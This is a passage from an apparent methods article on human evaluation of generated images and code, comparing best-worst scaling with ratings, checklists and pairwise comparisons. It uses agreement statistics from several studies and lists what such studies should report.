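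Specific labels also improve agreement. Otani and colleagues first asked crowdworkers to rate image quality from "very poor" to "very good", and alpha was 0.18. When they instead asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and described each of the five options, alpha rose to 0.39.

**Tracking progress over time.** Otani and colleagues accept that comparisons are easier for annotators and more consistent, but they chose ratings because comparisons need shared baseline systems, which quickly go out of date. Ratings can carry over from one study to another. In the seed-pruning study, the human scores for standard versions of the image models closely matched those an earlier paper had reported.

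This works only if the later study uses the same wording, kind of annotators and screen layout as the earlier one. In a pilot by Otani and colleagues, Stable Diffusion images scored 3.81 for realism with lightly screened crowdworkers and 2.65 with workers who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification. The lightly screened group was also the fastest, and its alpha was 0.11 against 0.53. In the translation study, the weakest of ten systems averaged 58.0 when annotators saw one translation at a time and 66.0 when they saw four.

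**Adding systems later.** Rating a fifth system in the example study takes 600 new ratings. With BWS, adding one 4-tuple per prompt would also take 600 questions, but annotators would have to look at old outputs 1,800 times.

Ratings can also be reused when systems produce the same output more than once, whereas BWS scores can't. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) had eight annotators judge the drawings from edited TikZ programs. Many of the edits were identical or nearly identical, so the annotators covered 15,345 drawings by scoring 3,907 distinct items once each.

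Checklists are better than BWS for finding particular faults, because you can't tell from a BWS pick why an output lost. People can also agree very well on checklists. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests image generators that combine several reference images. Five annotators answered yes/no items about each of 800 images, which four generators made for 200 cases, and alpha was 0.88. The checklists had 5,924 items in total, so the study needed 29,620 answers, while a BWS study of the same images would have needed 1,000.

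Detailed diagnosis also takes longer per image. Annotators for *ImagenWorld* (2026) took 30 to 90 seconds to tag the faulty objects and regions in each generated image, and the researchers capped them at 200 images a week to limit fatigue. At that speed, the 400 outputs of the example study would take six annotators 20 to 60 hours in total.

The best format depends on the kind of fault being judged. For text inside images, alpha in the skill-aligned study was 0.63 when annotators answered one yes/no question about whether the text was correct, 0.81 when they gave a 1–5 rating, and 0.89 when they checked each word. For landmarks, artistic styles and named characters, annotators often didn't know what the subject should look like, and they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing them three reference images cut that to 2.5%. BWS studies on such prompts should also include reference images,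 because a forced pick hides an annotator's uncertainty.

### How reliable are ratings of graphics?

Two 2026 studies of graphics code got good agreement from ordinary ratings, which weakens the argument that annotators can't use a scale consistently.

*Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) tested how well models can write Python code that redraws a given chart, diagram or scene. Four annotators rated 180 redrawn images from 0 to 5. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs, was 0.753 for a single annotator and 0.924 for the average of four. This version of the correlation also drops when some annotators are harsher than others, so these four must have used the scale in much the same way.

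In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) collected 12,957 ratings of how well SVG images match their captions. Three people re-rated 100 of the examples. Their average weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.80, and their scores were within one point of each other on 83% of the examples. However, most items in the full dataset have only one rating.

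Both studies covered a wide range of quality, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The 180 Python outputs came from six models of very different strength, and the SVGs for each caption ranged from faithful to unrelated. Agreement would be harder to reach when comparing four strong systems that all draw nearly the right figure.

### When to show two outputs at a time

With only two systems, BWS is the same as pairwise comparison. Pairs also suit outputs too large to show four at once.

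*ComUICoder* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a system that turns screenshots of long commercial webpages into code. Five annotators with professional web experience saw a reference page and two attempts to copy it, in random order and with the method names hidden. They chose the closer copy or called a tie. Across 100 pages, alpha was 0.88, far above the near-zero values in some of the crowdworker studies in the previous section.

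The instructions probably explain part of that agreement. Annotators had to compare content first, then layout if the content was about equally good, and style only if layout was too. A BWS study could borrow this rule, but a page with one missing section could then lose to a complete page that is ugly and hard to use. The researchers in effect decided in advance what "closer" means, so the agreement partly reflects how well people follow the rule.

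Large open leaderboards also tend to use pairs, because new systems keep arriving, each visitor sees only a few outputs, and a statistical model has to link the results. Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by public votes, works this way, and two long answers are about as much as one can ask a volunteer to read. But K-Sort Arena, a leaderboard for generative models, shows people several outputs at once, as Zouhar and colleagues note.

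### Code is more than its picture

In *Vision2Code*, *SVG-Score* and the TikZ-editing study, annotators judged the drawing, as they did in the BWS studies of TikZ. The points above about images therefore all apply to these judgments.

A computer can check correctness, such as whether a program runs, whether a button opens the right page, or whether changing a number in the data changes the height of a bar. Such checks are faster than human evaluation and don't need a ranking. They also detect programs that produce no image to compare. In the Python study, letting the model Qwen3.5-397B reason before answering raised its average score from 2.41 to 3.00 out of 5, but the share of its programs that produced an image fell from 87.9% to 81.6%. A BWS study that excluded the failed programs would have shown annotators only the improvement.

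(Tests don't replace looking. A program that draws an arrow backwards runs perfectly well.)

Someone has to read the source code to judge its readability. Some of the webpage results show that looking at the rendered output is not enough. The table compares three methods on how much of the reference page's layout they matched and how much of their code was repeated.

| Method | Matched area (0–1) | Repeated lines of code |
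| --- | --- | --- |
| One direct instruction to the model | 0.85 | 23% |
| LayoutCoder, an earlier system | 0.87 | 57% |
| ComUICoder | 0.93 | 2% |

LayoutCoder's pages matched slightly better than those from the direct instruction, but more than half of its code was repetition. Annotators who compare screenshots would not notice this, though anyone who has to change the page later would. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured repetition and reuse with a program, separately from the human comparison. Cipriano and colleagues likewise warn that their scores do not cover editability, layer organization or code quality.

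An automatic count of repeated lines doesn't measure whether the names make sense or whether someone new to the code could find the line to change. People have to compare programs to judge that, and 4-tuples are probably too large. Four TikZ programs as long as the human-made ones in the 2023 study by Belouadi and colleagues would total about 3,700 tokens, or several pages of dense code for a single question. Pairs are more realistic, or 3-tuples if the programs are short. The question should specify a task, such as "Which program would be easiest to change so that the boxes are blue?", because "Which code is cleaner?" lets each programmer apply a different standard.

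### Combining methods

The easiest addition to BWS is a shortened form of Orme's question about whether all, some or none of the items pass. After picking the best and worst outputs, annotators say whether the best one is good enough to use. If it isn't, none of the four are. These answers give the share of prompts on which at least one system succeeded.

When the best output is usable, asking whether the worst is usable too gives a lower and upper limit on how often each system's output is usable. Suppose that in 600 answers, annotators judge even the best output unusable 120 times, even the worst usable 180 times, and the best usable but the worst unusable 300 times. In those 300, system A is best 150 times, worst 30 times and neither 120 times. A's output was usable in at least 180 + 150 = 330 cases (55%) and at most 330 + 120 = 450 (75%). If that range is too wide, annotators can answer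 the question for the two middle outputs as well. As with Orme's question, the percentages depend on how strict the annotators are.

If researchers also compare the two middle outputs directly to get a complete ranking, they collect 1,800 answers in the example study, half as many as full pairwise comparison requires.

Annotators can also skip the best and worst picks and instead rate all the outputs for a prompt on one screen. The annotators for *SVG-Score* saw seven SVGs for a caption together, scored each from 1 to 5, and could revise the scores before moving on. The ratings also served as preferences, since the higher-rated of two SVGs counted as the preferred one. In *Contrastive ESA*, annotators similarly see outputs together on one screen.

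Other outputs on the screen affect ratings only slightly. Translations scored about 0.5 points out of 100 lower on average when shown next to a stronger one. The effect can be much larger in best-worst scaling (BWS).

For four systems and a handful of careful annotators, side-by-side rating is a strong alternative to BWS. It takes four answers per screen instead of two, but it also records how good each output is. However, annotators can give every output a 4. Neither of these studies collected BWS picks, so they don't show which method would rank close systems more reliably. A pilot can show whether the ratings bunch together, in which case forced picks are worth collecting.

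### What a BWS study should report

Papers often omit basic details of their human evaluations. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation, 20 of which included a human evaluation. Of those 20, 18 gave the number of samples, only four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how well the annotators agreed. Most also omitted the annotators' pay and selection criteria.

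A BWS study needs a few more details than a rating study, because its scores depend on what annotators saw together. Readers need to know:

- The exact wording of the question, any order of priority among criteria, and whether annotators compared outputs with a caption, a human-made image or both. A vague "best" hides the same problem that Yang and colleagues found with automatic metrics, which papers often use without saying which aspect of quality they measure.
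- The size of the tuples, which systems were in them, whether a human-made item was among them, and how the researchers grouped and shuffled the items.
- How many prompts there were and where they came from, how many people answered each question, and how many questions each person answered.
- Who the annotators were, what they earned, how long a question took, which check questions they faced, and how many people the researchers removed.
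- What happened to outputs that failed to compile or render, with the failure rate and number of attempts for each system.
- The shares of best and worst picks separately, alongside the BWS scores, and a confidence interval for each difference between systems that the paper makes a claim about.
- Split-half reliability, with the method of splitting, whether the value includes the Spearman–Brown correction, and a second value without any human-made item.
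- The raw picks, with an anonymous code for each annotator, and a copy of the interface.

If space is short, the raw best and worst picks are the most important data to include. Others can use them to recompute the scores and agreement, fit a different model, or find that two of the six annotators preferred a different system from everyone else.
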